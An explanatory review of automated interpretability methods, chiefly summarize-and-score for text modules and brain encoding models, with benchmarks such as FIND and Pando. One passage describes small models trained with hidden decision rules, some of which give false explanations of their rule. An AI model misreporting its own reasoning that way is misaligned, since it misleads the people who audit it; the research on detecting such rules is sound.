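# Natural-language explanations of text modules and brain responses, and how synthetic text tests them

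## What a text module is and what an explanation of one claims

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the parts of another model respond to. The descriptions are short phrases such as "names of parks", "laughter or amusement" and "food preparation". Researchers produced them first for neurons in artificial networks and, since 2023, also for small patches of human cortex. In both settings, they test a description by having a language model write new text that fits it and measuring whether the neuron or patch responds more to that text than to other text.

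Researchers described the parts of neural networks in words before they used language models to do it. In 2017 Kádár and colleagues manually reviewed the short phrases that most activated parts of a text network, and in 2019 Na and colleagues used a grammatical parse to condense the sentences that most activated each unit. In vision research, Bau and colleagues sorted the units of image networks into categories in 2017, and in 2022 Hernandez and colleagues built MILAN, a system that wrote free-form descriptions of vision neurons from the image patches that activated them. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe some 300,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) called this the largest effort of its kind at that point.

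### Text modules

*Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) defines a text module as any function that takes in a piece of text and returns one number on a continuous scale. This definition is broad enough to cover both neural networks and brains.

A neuron in a language model almost qualifies as a text module. It is a single number in the model's internal state, but the model recomputes it at every token (a word or fragment of a word), so a twelve-token sentence yields twelve values that researchers must reduce to one. Singh and colleagues average over the sequence. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, take the highest value instead, on the grounds that a neuron that fires strongly on only one word has still responded. In a long sentence,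 a neuron that fires only at "sautéed" looks strongly responsive if we take the highest value but nearly silent if we take the average.

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that reacts strongly to the word "each" and also to various unrelated general words. No short phrase accurately describes such a unit. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rebuild the model's activity from a small number of active parts at a time. Each part, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the model's activity, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. The strength of that direction in a given text is again a number. Researchers hope that each feature will keep to one topic. Puri and colleagues regard the reliability of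 SAEs as an open question, since different studies have found that SAEs vary considerably in what they pick out.

The other kind of text module relevant here is a fitted model of one spot in the human brain, which takes text and predicts the response at that spot.

Singh and colleagues' method requires only black-box access to the module. The experimenter puts text in and reads a number out, without needing weights, gradients or knowledge of its internal structure, so the same procedure works on a neuron and on a model of cortex. Querying a module this way shows what excites it, but not what the rest of the system does with its activity. The method also assumes that a concise phrase for the module exists, and it examines only the module's strongest responses.

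### From a brain scan to a text module

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, not the firing of nerve cells. Active tissue draws in oxygenated blood, which slightly changes the magnetic signal, and the scanner returns one number for each small cube of brain, or voxel, at each reading. In the recordings that Singh and colleagues used, made at the University of Texas at Austin, a voxel is 2.6 millimetres on a side and a reading comes every two seconds. Roughly 90,000 voxels per person lie close enough to the cortical surface for analysis. Each holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a voxel could plausibly be polysemantic too.

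The signal is also slow, peaking about six seconds after a word. The speaker keeps talking during that time, and *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) reports about six words for every brain image. A single reading therefore mixes responses to perhaps eighteen words, so a voxel's response to one word, such as "onion", can't be read directly from the recording.

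An encoding model avoids this problem by learning to predict the brain readings from the text, using data from many hours of listening. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) built theirs from about 20 hours of spoken stories for each of three people.

1. People transcribe the stories, and software lines the transcript up with the audio. In the dataset of LeBel and colleagues a human then checked and corrected the timing of each word.
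2. A language model reads the transcript. For every word, the researchers save the activity of one of its intermediate layers, a list of thousands of numbers. Antonello and colleagues did this with two models, LLaMA and OPT, each with 30 billion parameters.
3. A filter blends the lists for neighbouring words so that there is one list per brain image.
4. A regression finds, for each voxel separately, the weights that best turn those lists into the recorded response.
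5. The researchers play stories that played no part in the fitting, and correlate the predicted with the recorded response.

The regression handles the slowness of blood by looking back in time. Write $\mathbf{x}(t)$ for the list of language-model numbers at time $t$ in seconds, and $\hat{B}_v(t)$ for the predicted response of voxel $v$. Then

$$\hat{B}_v(t) = \sum_{d \in \{2,4,6,8\}} \mathbf{w}_{v,d} \cdot \mathbf{x}(t-d)$$

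with a separate set of weights $\mathbf{w}_{v,d}$ for each delay $d$. With thousands of numbers per word and four delays, the weights for one voxel run into the tens of thousands, against about 33,000 readings to fit them from. Ordinary least squares would happily memorise the noise. Ridge regression, the standard choice, adds a penalty on large weights, and the separate test stories catch whatever memorising remains.

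The LLaMA-based models of Antonello and colleagues reached a correlation of about 0.13 with held-out responses, averaged over voxels. The researchers excluded every voxel at or below 0.15, and the 1,500 they explained averaged 0.35, which is around an eighth of the variance. That eighth is a larger share of the variance a model could predict, because a person's response to the same story varies between playings in ways no model can predict. The resulting limit is called the noise ceiling, and *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes how to estimate it from repeated playings.

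The fitted model is now a text module, and it can be run on new text without scanning anyone. The stories contain about 140,000 distinct three-word sequences, which would take some 78 hours to present to a person in the scanner at one every two seconds. Singh and colleagues found that the sequences with the highest predicted response for one voxel included "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and a language model summarised these and others as "food preparation".

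### Explaining the model is not yet explaining the brain

The need for such summaries is fairly recent. According to Microsoft's project page, Huth and colleagues built their 2016 encoding models from interpretable word features, and could directly map which features each part of the cortex responded to most. Features from language models predict brain responses much better but are nearly impossible to interpret. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, which announced that *Nature Neuroscience* had accepted the work of Antonello and colleagues, presents verbal explanations as the way to recover understanding from these predictive models.

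But the phrase "food preparation" summarises how a regression responds to three-word snippets, and it may not fit the voxel, for several reasons. The regression was trained only on the topics the storytellers talked about. If people in the podcasts mostly cook for their families, the regression can attribute to cooking a response that is really to families. Antonello and colleagues point out that their data are noisy and limited in scope, so a voxel can appear well predicted while its encoding model is wrong. They also warn that the models are less reliable on text unlike the stories they were trained on, and a three-word snippet is rather unlike a story.

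Good prediction on held-out stories shows only that *some* information in the features is also present in the voxel's activity, as Dupré la Tour and colleagues put it. A language model's activity carries information about topic, grammar, tone and much else, and the correlation does not identify which of these the voxel's activity reflects. An *eLife* commentary, *Language Models*, describes how easily researchers can conclude too much from such a correlation. Earlier studies had used encoding models to argue that the brain predicts upcoming words. Schönmann and colleagues applied the same reasoning to two systems that do not predict, and found that both met the criteria for prediction.

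Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that a match between language models and brains can narrow down the possible mechanisms of language without identifying one. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports disagreement over whether models that predict brain activity will explain it at all. Murphy's objection mostly doesn't apply to an explanation like "food preparation", which describes which text raises a response, not how the tissue computes it. But an explanation that fits the model may still not fit the voxel, and checking that takes new recordings. Antonello and colleagues made some by writing stories to fit their explanations and scanning the same three people again.

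### Four things one phrase can mean

Suppose, then, that somebody labels a module "food preparation". A reader could take the label to mean any of the following:

- Text about food preparation raises the module's response.
- Only text about food preparation does.
- The phrase predicts how strongly the module responds to each passage of ordinary text.
- The module's activity makes the model that contains it more likely to write about food preparation.

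These come apart, and each needs its own kind of test.

The synthetic text test checks whether text that fits the explanation raises the module's response. A helper model writes sentences about chopping and frying, and the experimenter compares the module's response to them with its response to other text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use five fitting and five non-fitting sentences and check only which group has the higher mean response. Puri and colleagues compute a score they call clarity. They pair every fitting text with every non-fitting text, count how often the fitting one produces the higher response, and rescale the result so that 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. They draw the non-fitting texts from a natural corpus, because a language model told to avoid a subject may mention it anyway.

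Even this modest claim depends on what counts as fitting. Huang and colleagues treat the meaning of an explanation as a set of strings, which is infinite in principle, so any experiment can test only part of it. They note that English speakers disagree on whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003. A label can also fail when it is nearly right. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the idiom "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt"; a helper model given that label writes about trousers. A label that names content also implies that form is irrelevant. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests this by checking whether features respond to the same sentence when it is paraphrased in English, translated into Russian, or translated into Serbian and written in each of its two alphabets.

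Whether *only* such text raises the response is a question that a handful of synthetic sentences cannot answer. A unit that fires for recipes and also for chess openings passes the test above with ease, since no one thought to write about chess. The experimenter has to work from the other end: search a large body of ordinary text for whatever activates the unit most, then see how much of it concerns food. Huang and colleagues put both requirements into one condition, that a neuron $a$ is active on an input $q$ exactly when $q$ belongs to the set of strings the explanation $E$ picks out:

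$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in [\![E]\!]$$

An explanation can fail because the neuron does not fire on text that fits it (a Type I error, in their usage) or because the neuron fires on text that does not fit (Type II). Puri and colleagues' purity score measures the second kind of failure and is low for polysemantic units.

Evidence that a feature raises a voxel's response doesn't show that the voxel responds only to that feature, though the two claims are easy to confuse. A paragraph about cooking also mentions hands, knives, quantities and kitchens, so a voxel that responds to hand movements would respond to it just as well. The Microsoft Research post therefore goes too far when it says that in the scanner "the region lights up only if the explanation is right". Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues make this objection for pictures in *From Activation to Causality*, where they argue that strong activation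 may come from cues that merely accompany the concept. Antonello and colleagues are more careful than the post, saying that a successful explanation shows its feature to be relevant but doesn't rule out that some other feature drives the same voxel.

Predicting graded responses is a still stronger requirement. A yes-or-no reading of "food preparation" does not determine whether a full recipe should produce a bigger response than a character buttering toast in passing. The test is to forecast the response to every passage from the phrase alone, then correlate the forecasts with the real responses. For units in language models, this is the simulation score of Bills and colleagues, in which a language model makes the forecasts. For voxels, the forecasts are compared with held-out responses to stories. Puri and colleagues' responsiveness score is a partial test. It compares natural passages that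 clearly express the concept with passages that clearly do not, but excludes those that express it partially, a rule that *Semantic Regexes* (2025) later adopted. A correct phrase can also score badly if cooking hardly comes up in the test stories, because there is then little for the phrase to predict.

Nothing described so far tests how the unit affects the model's output. Testing that requires changing the unit's activity inside the model, which black-box access does not allow. Huang and colleagues run a model on "The year after Y is" with one year in place of Y, replace a neuron's value with the one it took for a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues force a feature to a high value, let the model write, and ask a judge model to distinguish the resulting text from text produced by forcing other features. What a unit responds to and what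 it promotes can differ. In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' examples, a feature is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it pushes the model towards the concept of war. The two descriptions make sense together, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but nobody would have guessed one from the other.

None of this work tests the fourth reading for voxels, because a scanner records activity without altering it. When Antonello and colleagues call their testing "causal", they mean that they chose the text and the text changed the response. This tests what raises a voxel's activity. Finding out what the rest of the brain would do differently if the "food preparation" voxel stopped responding would require stimulation or lesion studies.

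## How summarize-and-score finds and rates an explanation

Singh and colleagues' method, Summarize and Score (SASC), uses a language model, called the helper model, to propose short phrases that might explain a text module. The helper model also writes new text to fit each phrase. SASC then chooses which phrase to return based on how the module responds to the new text.

### From a corpus to one phrase

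For a single module the procedure is:

1. Software collects every distinct three-word sequence in a corpus and runs each one through the module.
2. It takes the 50 sequences with the highest responses and draws 30 of them at random.
3. The helper model reads the 30 sequences and names a theme they share. SASC keeps five such answers as candidate explanations.
4. For each candidate, the helper model writes ten texts similar to the concept and ten that are not similar to it.
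5. Software runs all twenty through the module and subtracts the mean response to the unrelated texts from the mean response to the related ones.
6. SASC returns the candidate with the largest difference, and reports that difference as its explanation score.

The first step uses most of the computing, and the amount it needs grows in proportion to the number of distinct sequences. The podcast stories contain 140,000, while the Wikipedia text that Singh and colleagues used to explain units in BERT, an older language model, contains 9.2 million. A sample of the sequences is often enough. On modules that the researchers had built to have a known answer, the explanations stopped improving at around 100,000 sequences.

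The random draw in the second step is meant to keep the few most extreme sequences from determining the theme by themselves. The prompt in the third step is simple. It lists the phrases, asks for their common theme and leaves a blank. Singh and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 from early 2023 as the helper model. Antonello and colleagues kept the prompts and the draw of 30 from 50 for their brain experiments, but switched to GPT-4 and added single words and two-word sequences to the search.

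### The explanation score

Write $f$ for the module, $\text{Text}^+$ for text related to the explanation and $\text{Text}^-$ for unrelated text. Then

$$\text{explanation score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{Text}^+) - f(\text{Text}^-)\right]}{\sigma_f}$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the module's responses to the corpus. Suppose a module's response averages 1.1 on ten texts about food preparation and 0.3 on ten unrelated texts, and that its standard deviation over the corpus is 0.5. The difference is 0.8, and dividing by 0.5 gives a score of 1.6.

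Dividing by the standard deviation puts modules on a common scale, since one neuron may range between 0 and 0.01 and another between 0 and 50, but it doesn't make their scores fully comparable. If an idealised unit is either on (1) or off (0), and is on for a fraction $p$ of the corpus, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A perfect explanation, where every related text turns the unit on and no unrelated text does, then scores $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 2 for a unit that is on half the time and about 10 for one that is on for one text in a hundred. A score of 2 could therefore mean a perfect explanation of a unit that is often on or a mediocre explanation of one that is rarely on.

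SASC returns the best of its five candidates even when all five are bad, so a user has to check the score before believing the phrase. For one BERT unit, it returned "numbers", which scored −0.08. For another unit, it returned "concept of thinking, remembering, and having memories", which scored 11.19. People had earlier labelled that unit with the noun "mind" and its dictionary definition, but their label scored only 0.77.

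Gaps of that size also occur between phrases with nearly the same meaning. For another BERT unit, the human label "left. Verb. leaving, exiting" scored 4.44, while SASC's "leaving or being left" scored 0.90. The most likely reason is that the helper model wrote different texts for the two phrases, perhaps using the word "left" more often in one set. A score depends on both the phrase and the twenty texts that the helper model happened to write for it.

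### Why proposing and testing are separate

SASC rates a theme by measuring how strongly the module responds to text about it, rather than by asking the language model that named the theme to rate its own answer. The language model may have based the theme on only a few of the 30 sequences, or produced a plausible phrase that fits none of them especially well, and it could repeat that mistake when rating the theme. If the theme is wrong, text about it will usually leave the module's response near its ordinary level, and the score will be low.

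The separation also leaves the helper model with two tasks, summarising a list and writing about a topic, that are easier than forecasting a unit's activity, as the simulation score requires. Singh and colleagues give the simplicity of these tasks as their main defence against hallucination. The prompt for the test text contains only the candidate phrase, not the sequences it summarises, so a candidate can't score well merely because the helper model copied those sequences. On modules with a known answer, SASC recovered the right phrase more often with the scoring step than without it.

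The defence is weaker for the unrelated texts. Singh and colleagues want these to be neutral and leave out the concept, and they warn that the score will be biased if the helper model writes them badly. If the ten texts "not similar to" food preparation all happen to be about something else the module responds to, a correct explanation will look wrong. They suggest drawing neutral text from a general corpus instead, which some later methods do.

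### Why a phrase can be too narrow and still score well

A hypothetical unit responds with 1 to any text about an animal and with 0 to everything else. For the candidate "dogs", the helper model writes ten texts about dogs, and the unit responds to all of them. One of the ten unrelated texts might mention a horse. The difference in average response is then 0.9, compared with 1.0 for the correct explanation, "animals". If none of the unrelated texts mentions an animal, both phrases score 1.0, even though "dogs" leaves out most of the text that activates the unit, such as text about cats, birds and fish.

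An explanation that is too broad lowers the score much more than one that is too narrow. If a unit responds only to dogs and the candidate explanation is "animals", perhaps three of the ten generated texts will involve a dog, so the score falls to 0.3.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested this asymmetry across 18 measures of explanation quality. They class SASC's score as closely related to the mean activation difference, which is the average response where the concept is present minus the average where it is absent. They started with correct labels for which inputs contain a unit's concept, then either deleted half of the positive labels at random, to mimic a phrase that is too narrow, or doubled their number by adding random ones, to mimic one that is too broad. A sound measure should fall in both cases. The mean activation difference fell for 99%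 of units when the labels were too broad but for only 60% when they were too narrow, well below the 90% they required for a pass.

The cause is rarity. One of their illustrations has six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that responds only to pets. The table gives the mean activation difference for four explanations of that neuron, first on the six pictures and then after the addition of 994 pictures without animals. (The scores and the extra pictures are a calculation added here to their example.)

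| Explanation | Six pictures | A thousand pictures |
|---|---|---|
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| cat | 0.6 | 0.998 |
| animal | undefined, as every picture shows one | 0.5 |

The explanation "dog" doesn't cover the cat. With six pictures, the cat is a quarter of the comparison group, so missing it lowers the score noticeably. With a thousand pictures, the cat is one of 998 in that group, and the penalty is negligible. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so the penalty for missing one is usually this small.

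Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a stricter measure is awkward to use with generated text, because the experimenter knows only which texts the helper model wrote to fit the phrase. Some of the other texts may also fit it, but nobody has labelled them. A measure that falls when labels are missing would therefore mark down correct explanations. A measure that tolerates missing labels avoids this problem, but it doesn't penalize phrases that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest also measuring how much of the unit's strong activity on existing text the phrase covers, as Huang and colleagues did. Another option is to have a model judge whether each text fits the phrase, including the texts written as unrelated.

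Polysemantic units have the same problem. "Recipes" is too narrow an explanation for the unit that also responds to chess openings. The problem also occurs in the brain work, where Antonello and colleagues obtained the explanation "birthdays" for one voxel. They doubt that human cortex has a birthday area and think it more plausible that the voxel responds to something more general, such as social gatherings. Text about birthdays is also about social gatherings, so a high response to it fits either explanation.

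An explanation can also become too narrow before scoring. The top 50 of 140,000 sequences are about one in 2,800. If a unit responds very strongly to dogs and fairly strongly to other animals, all 50 may be about dogs, and nothing in them would lead the helper model to propose "animals".

### How picking the best of five inflates the score

SASC uses the same twenty texts to choose a candidate explanation and to report its score. The chosen candidate tends to be one whose texts happened to suit the module, so its score is too high on average, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

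The size of the effect is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. Suppose that the module's responses to texts of each kind vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_f$, that errors are independent and normal, and that all five candidates are equally good. In units of $\sigma_f$, the standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 0.45$$

The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying gives $1.16 \times 0.45 \approx 0.52$, so the winning score overstates the true score by about half a standard deviation. Singh and colleagues did not measure this overstatement.

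Half a standard deviation matters at the scores SASC typically produces. When Singh and colleagues sorted their BERT explanations by topic, they left out those that scored below 1 because they considered them less likely to be correct. Under the same assumptions, a single worthless candidate with a true score of 0 would reach 1 about 1.3% of the time, and the best of five such candidates would do so about 6% of the time.

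Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the inflation. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt standard results to systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. In their model, if the candidates' true scores vary with standard deviation $s$ and each measurement has error $e$, the expected overstatement is

$$\kappa_K \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

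where $\kappa_K$ is the expected highest of $K$ standard normal draws, 1.16 for five. With $s = 0$ this gives the 0.52 above. With $s$ equal to the error of 0.45 it gives 0.37, and on average the winner really is better than the average candidate by the same 0.37. So it is worth choosing among candidates even though the winner's score needs correcting.

The remedy is to write new text for the winning explanation and report its score on that text. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data to find an explanation and to evaluate it. SASC uses new text for its second step, but the score it reports is the same one it used to choose the explanation. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring on 64 items not used for selection removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. With ten new texts on each side, SASC's standard error would still be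 0.45. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 200 texts on each side, which is few compared with the 140,000 sequences the module has already processed.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a purely statistical correction that allows valid conclusions about the winning candidate without new data, even when the candidates' errors are related. Fresh text is so easy to generate for SASC that there seems little reason to prefer the correction. It could be more useful where every test requires scanner time.

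### What SASC cannot find

Singh and colleagues say that SASC assumes one concise phrase can explain a module, which excludes complicated functions and modules that respond to an incoherent set of inputs. SASC still produces a phrase for such a module, and the phrase may well score highly, as with recipes and chess.

Because only the strongest responses enter the search, SASC also ignores text that moderately excites the module and text that lowers its response below the usual level. Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the sequences differently, and other work offers evidence that this would help. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that explanations of sparse autoencoder features scored significantly better when the explaining model had examples from the whole range of activity than when it had only the top ones. Antonello and colleagues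 tested two explanations for each of several voxels and found that usually only one raised the response. They suspected that this was due to SASC's heavy reliance on the top sequences.

Three-word sequences such as "cut the apples" have too little context to show that a module responds to the end of a joke, to a pronoun whose referent appeared two sentences earlier, or to a position in the text. The restriction is especially odd for voxels, because three words take roughly a second to speak and the encoding models combine several seconds of speech. Longer sequences would help, but a corpus contains far more distinct ones, and the module has to process each of them.

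Finally, SASC is unlikely to propose a theme that is missing from the corpus. For example, Singh and colleagues note that a mathematical explanation is difficult to recover from a corpus that contains no mathematics. The podcast corpus consists of people telling personal stories, so a voxel that responded most strongly to algebra would get an explanation based on the closest material in those stories, perhaps "numbers" or "measurements".

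## Tests on modules whose correct explanation is known

In their main evaluation of SASC in 2023, Singh and colleagues built modules around phrases chosen in advance and tested whether SASC recovered them. This is a more direct check than the explanation score, because a high score doesn't prove that SASC has found the right phrase.

### The 54 modules

They started from 54 text datasets, each with a short phrase for what its texts have in common, such as "physics", "sarcasm" or "evacuation". To turn a phrase into a module, they used Instructor, an embedding model. It converts any text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $e(x)$ is the list for a text $x$ and $k$ is the phrase, the module is

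$$f_k(x) = -\lVert e(x) - e(k) \rVert$$

The response is the negative distance between the two lists, so it is highest for text whose meaning is close to the phrase. Four phrases occur twice with different datasets, so there are 50 distinct functions.

Singh and colleagues ran SASC on these modules in three settings. In the default setting, the three-word sequences came from the module's own dataset. In the second, they came from a dataset picked at random from the 54, which might contain little relevant text. In the third, the researchers added random noise to the module's responses, with a standard deviation three times that of the responses. The table shows the share of modules for which SASC returned a phrase essentially equivalent to the known one, averaged over three runs.

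| Setting | SASC | Without the scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Corpus from a random dataset | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Noisy module | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Two older methods did far worse in the default setting. The first uses the module's gradients to construct an input that activates it as strongly as possible, and it recovered 9% of the phrases. The second, topic modelling, sorts a corpus's vocabulary into 100 topics. It reached 11%, even though Singh and colleagues counted it as correct if the known phrase matched any of the top five words in any of the five best topics. They attributed the low score to the topics being shared across all modules, with few suited to any one module.

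SASC's accuracy depended little on the length of the word sequences or the model that proposed candidate explanations. It was 82% with two-word sequences, and 87% when the smaller model LLaMA-2 replaced GPT-3. The standard errors were three or four percentage points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

### What the 88% measures

In the default setting, the corpus reveals much of the answer. The physics module gets its sequences from texts about physics, so a helper model could probably propose "physics" after reading 30 random sequences, without anyone running the module. None of the baselines tests this. The second setting, which produced the 67%, avoids this problem but has the opposite one, because a corpus of film reviews may contain nothing about physics. A large general corpus would fall somewhere between these two cases.

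The noise in the third setting was severe. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sequences and the responses follow a normal distribution. Without noise, the 50 highest responses average 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. With the added noise, the 50 sequences with the highest noisy responses have true responses that average only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, so many of them have little to do with the phrase.

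However, Singh and colleagues added noise only when selecting sequences and scored the candidates on clean responses. That probably explains why scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in this setting, compared with 13 in each of the others. The same noise in the responses to the twenty test texts would have given every score an extra standard error of about 1.3, more than the cutoff of 1 that the researchers later used.

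Neither arrangement resembles a fitted model of a voxel, which always returns the same number for the same text and so has no random noise. Its errors are in its weights, so they are the same in both steps. If the regression has wrongly attributed a response to cooking, sequences about cooking will top the list and texts about cooking will also score well. The noisy setting therefore doesn't show that SASC works when the encoding model is badly fitted.

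The accuracy also depends on how matches are judged. Singh and colleagues first searched each explanation for listed words, then corrected the errors by hand. They describe these errors as relatively rare. Some of the lists are generous, because "grammar" counts as a match for both "ungrammatical" and "grammatical", and "abortion" for both the pro-life and the pro-choice dataset. The check therefore mostly tests whether an explanation has the right topic. But an automatic check gave a similar result. When a second embedding model compared each explanation with all 54 known answers, it ranked the right one first 81.5% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

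### Where SASC failed

Many of the successes were exact matches, such as "sports", or close paraphrases, such as "defining or explaining something" for "definition". Some errors were nearly right. For "derogatory", SASC returned "negative language and criticism", which is too broad but would still give a user a rough idea of what the module does.

For "ungrammatical" it returned "language". Singh and colleagues suggest two general causes of failure: short sequences can't capture some patterns, and some modules represent their phrase imperfectly. The second seems likely here, because the module measures closeness in meaning to the word "ungrammatical", and the texts closest to that word are probably about grammar and usage. "Him go store yesterday" is ungrammatical but is about shopping. If so, "language" may describe what the module does better than the supposedly correct answer. The known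 answer in these tests is what the builders intended a module to do, which can differ from what it does.

The design leaves out other difficulties. Each of the 54 modules was built to have a concise phrase that describes it and responds most strongly to a single meaning, so none resembles the unit that responds to both recipes and chess openings.

### Does a higher score mean a better explanation?

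In all three settings, explanations with higher scores were more often correct. This suggests that the score is useful when the correct explanation is unknown, but the modules tested all work the same way.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested scores on more varied units, including neurons in the final layer of image classifiers. Each of these neurons is trained to signal one category, so its correct explanation is known. The researchers paired every neuron with every candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. The mean activation difference, the measure closest to SASC's score, reached 0.70, while the correlation between a neuron's activity and the presence of the concept reached 0.88. A score like SASC's therefore carries information about correctness, but a user with labelled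 data can do better.

### FIND

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much larger benchmark than the set of 54 modules. It has 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of characters and 275 "synthetic neural modules" that work on words. Of these modules, 75 map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. The other 200 are text modules in the sense used here, because each takes a word or phrase and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly that input relates to a concept.

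To make one, the researchers instructed a language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if the input is related to, say, road transport and 0 if not. The module's response is the probability of a 1 relative to a 0:

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

Sixty of the 200 are polysemantic, meaning they respond to either of two unrelated concepts, such as winter sports and plants. None of the 54 modules does this.

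Schwettmann and colleagues also checked whether the modules respond to the concepts they are labeled with. The average response was 0.85 to words that people had listed for a module's concept and 0.08 to words listed for other concepts. Responses vary a good deal between modules. The hiking module averages only 0.38 on its own words, so if a method fails to find "hiking", the failure is partly due to the module.

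The main method tested on the benchmark was an agent, a language model that chooses its own inputs, reads the responses and revises its guess. In one run on the road transport module, GPT-4 tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" produced a high response. It then tried "bicycle" (0.41), "bus" (0.98), "boat" (0.0004) and "helicopter" (0.001), and concluded that the module responds to ground transportation vehicles.

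To grade each description, a separate evaluator model used it to choose the matching word from three, one related to the true concept and two taken from other modules. Guessing would score 0.33. The GPT-4 agent scored 0.56 on the concept modules. If each description either identified the right word or left the evaluator guessing, only about a third identified it. When GPT-4 instead received the module's responses to ten ready-made words, two of them related to the concept, it scored 0.89 without running its own experiments.

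The agent struggled to find anything that excited the module. It tended to begin with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a module for arachnids or *The New York Times*. This favours searching a whole corpus first, as SASC does. Schwettmann and colleagues didn't test SASC, and their methods had no equivalent of its scoring step.

For string functions, such as one that reverses a word and then replaces a letter, the result depends heavily on the grading. GPT-4's verbal descriptions scored 0.82 on the three-way choice, where a vague description is often enough to rule out the two random alternatives. When the researchers instead asked for code and required its output to match exactly on ten test inputs, the success rate was 0.23.

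The agent's clearest weakness was finding exceptions. For example, a function might return a country's capital but return "undefined" for countries in South America. The agent almost never discovered such exceptions, yet its descriptions scored slightly higher on functions that had them than on those that didn't, because only two of the ten test items involved the exception. When Schwettmann and colleagues had GPT-4 compare descriptions directly, it judged "transportation" and "road transportation" to be the same function. Comparing phrases, as in the 54-module test, can easily miss errors of this size. Over the whole benchmark, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of functions adequately.

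### Later benchmarks

Some later benchmarks test explanations of components with known roles inside transformers, the kind of network that language models use. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small transformers that implement short programs, such as one that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Earlier researchers had compiled the programs into networks, then retrained the networks so that their weights looked more natural but each part still did the same thing. Together, the networks have 163 components with known roles. These components pass lists of numbers to one another, so they are not text modules, and an agent may alter them as well as observe them.

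Across four language models, the best agent assigned the right one of five role tags to 79% of components. Giving every component the most common tag would score 44%. The written descriptions scored lower, averaging between 0.25 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the string functions, the agents could often tell roughly what a component does but not describe it precisely. The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. They more often went wrong when testing those hypotheses, because their plans were incomplete or their code failed to run.

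In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a known rule into whole models. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten listed facts, with a hidden rule that used between one and four of them. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, and asking them for it worked at least as well as any tool. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on gradients raised the agent's accuracy by three to five percentage points. SAE features with automatically written labels gave no reliable benefit.

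Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests why. The SAE features and similar tools mostly picked up which facts and values appeared in the text, whether or not the decision used them. A label can therefore correctly describe what activates a feature without helping to predict the model's decision. The researchers also used existing SAEs, trained before anyone planted the rules, so the SAEs may have had no features that represented those rules.

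### From known answers to unknown ones

Instead of artificial modules, researchers can use parts of real models that people have already explained, but those explanations are less certain to be correct. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's explanations with six published analyses. One analysis described a component as attending to the previous token, but in 150 examples of ordinary text, that token got the most attention only 42% of the time. The language model behind the agent could also recite the findings of the best-known analysis from memory, so agreement with that analysis didn't show that the agent had worked out the explanation itself.

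Built modules largely avoid both problems, but they are less realistic. Schwettmann and colleagues say theirs test capabilities that are "necessary, but not sufficient", and Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that struggles with simple planted rules is unlikely to work on real models. On this view, failures are more informative than successes, though the "ungrammatical" module shows that not every failure is informative.

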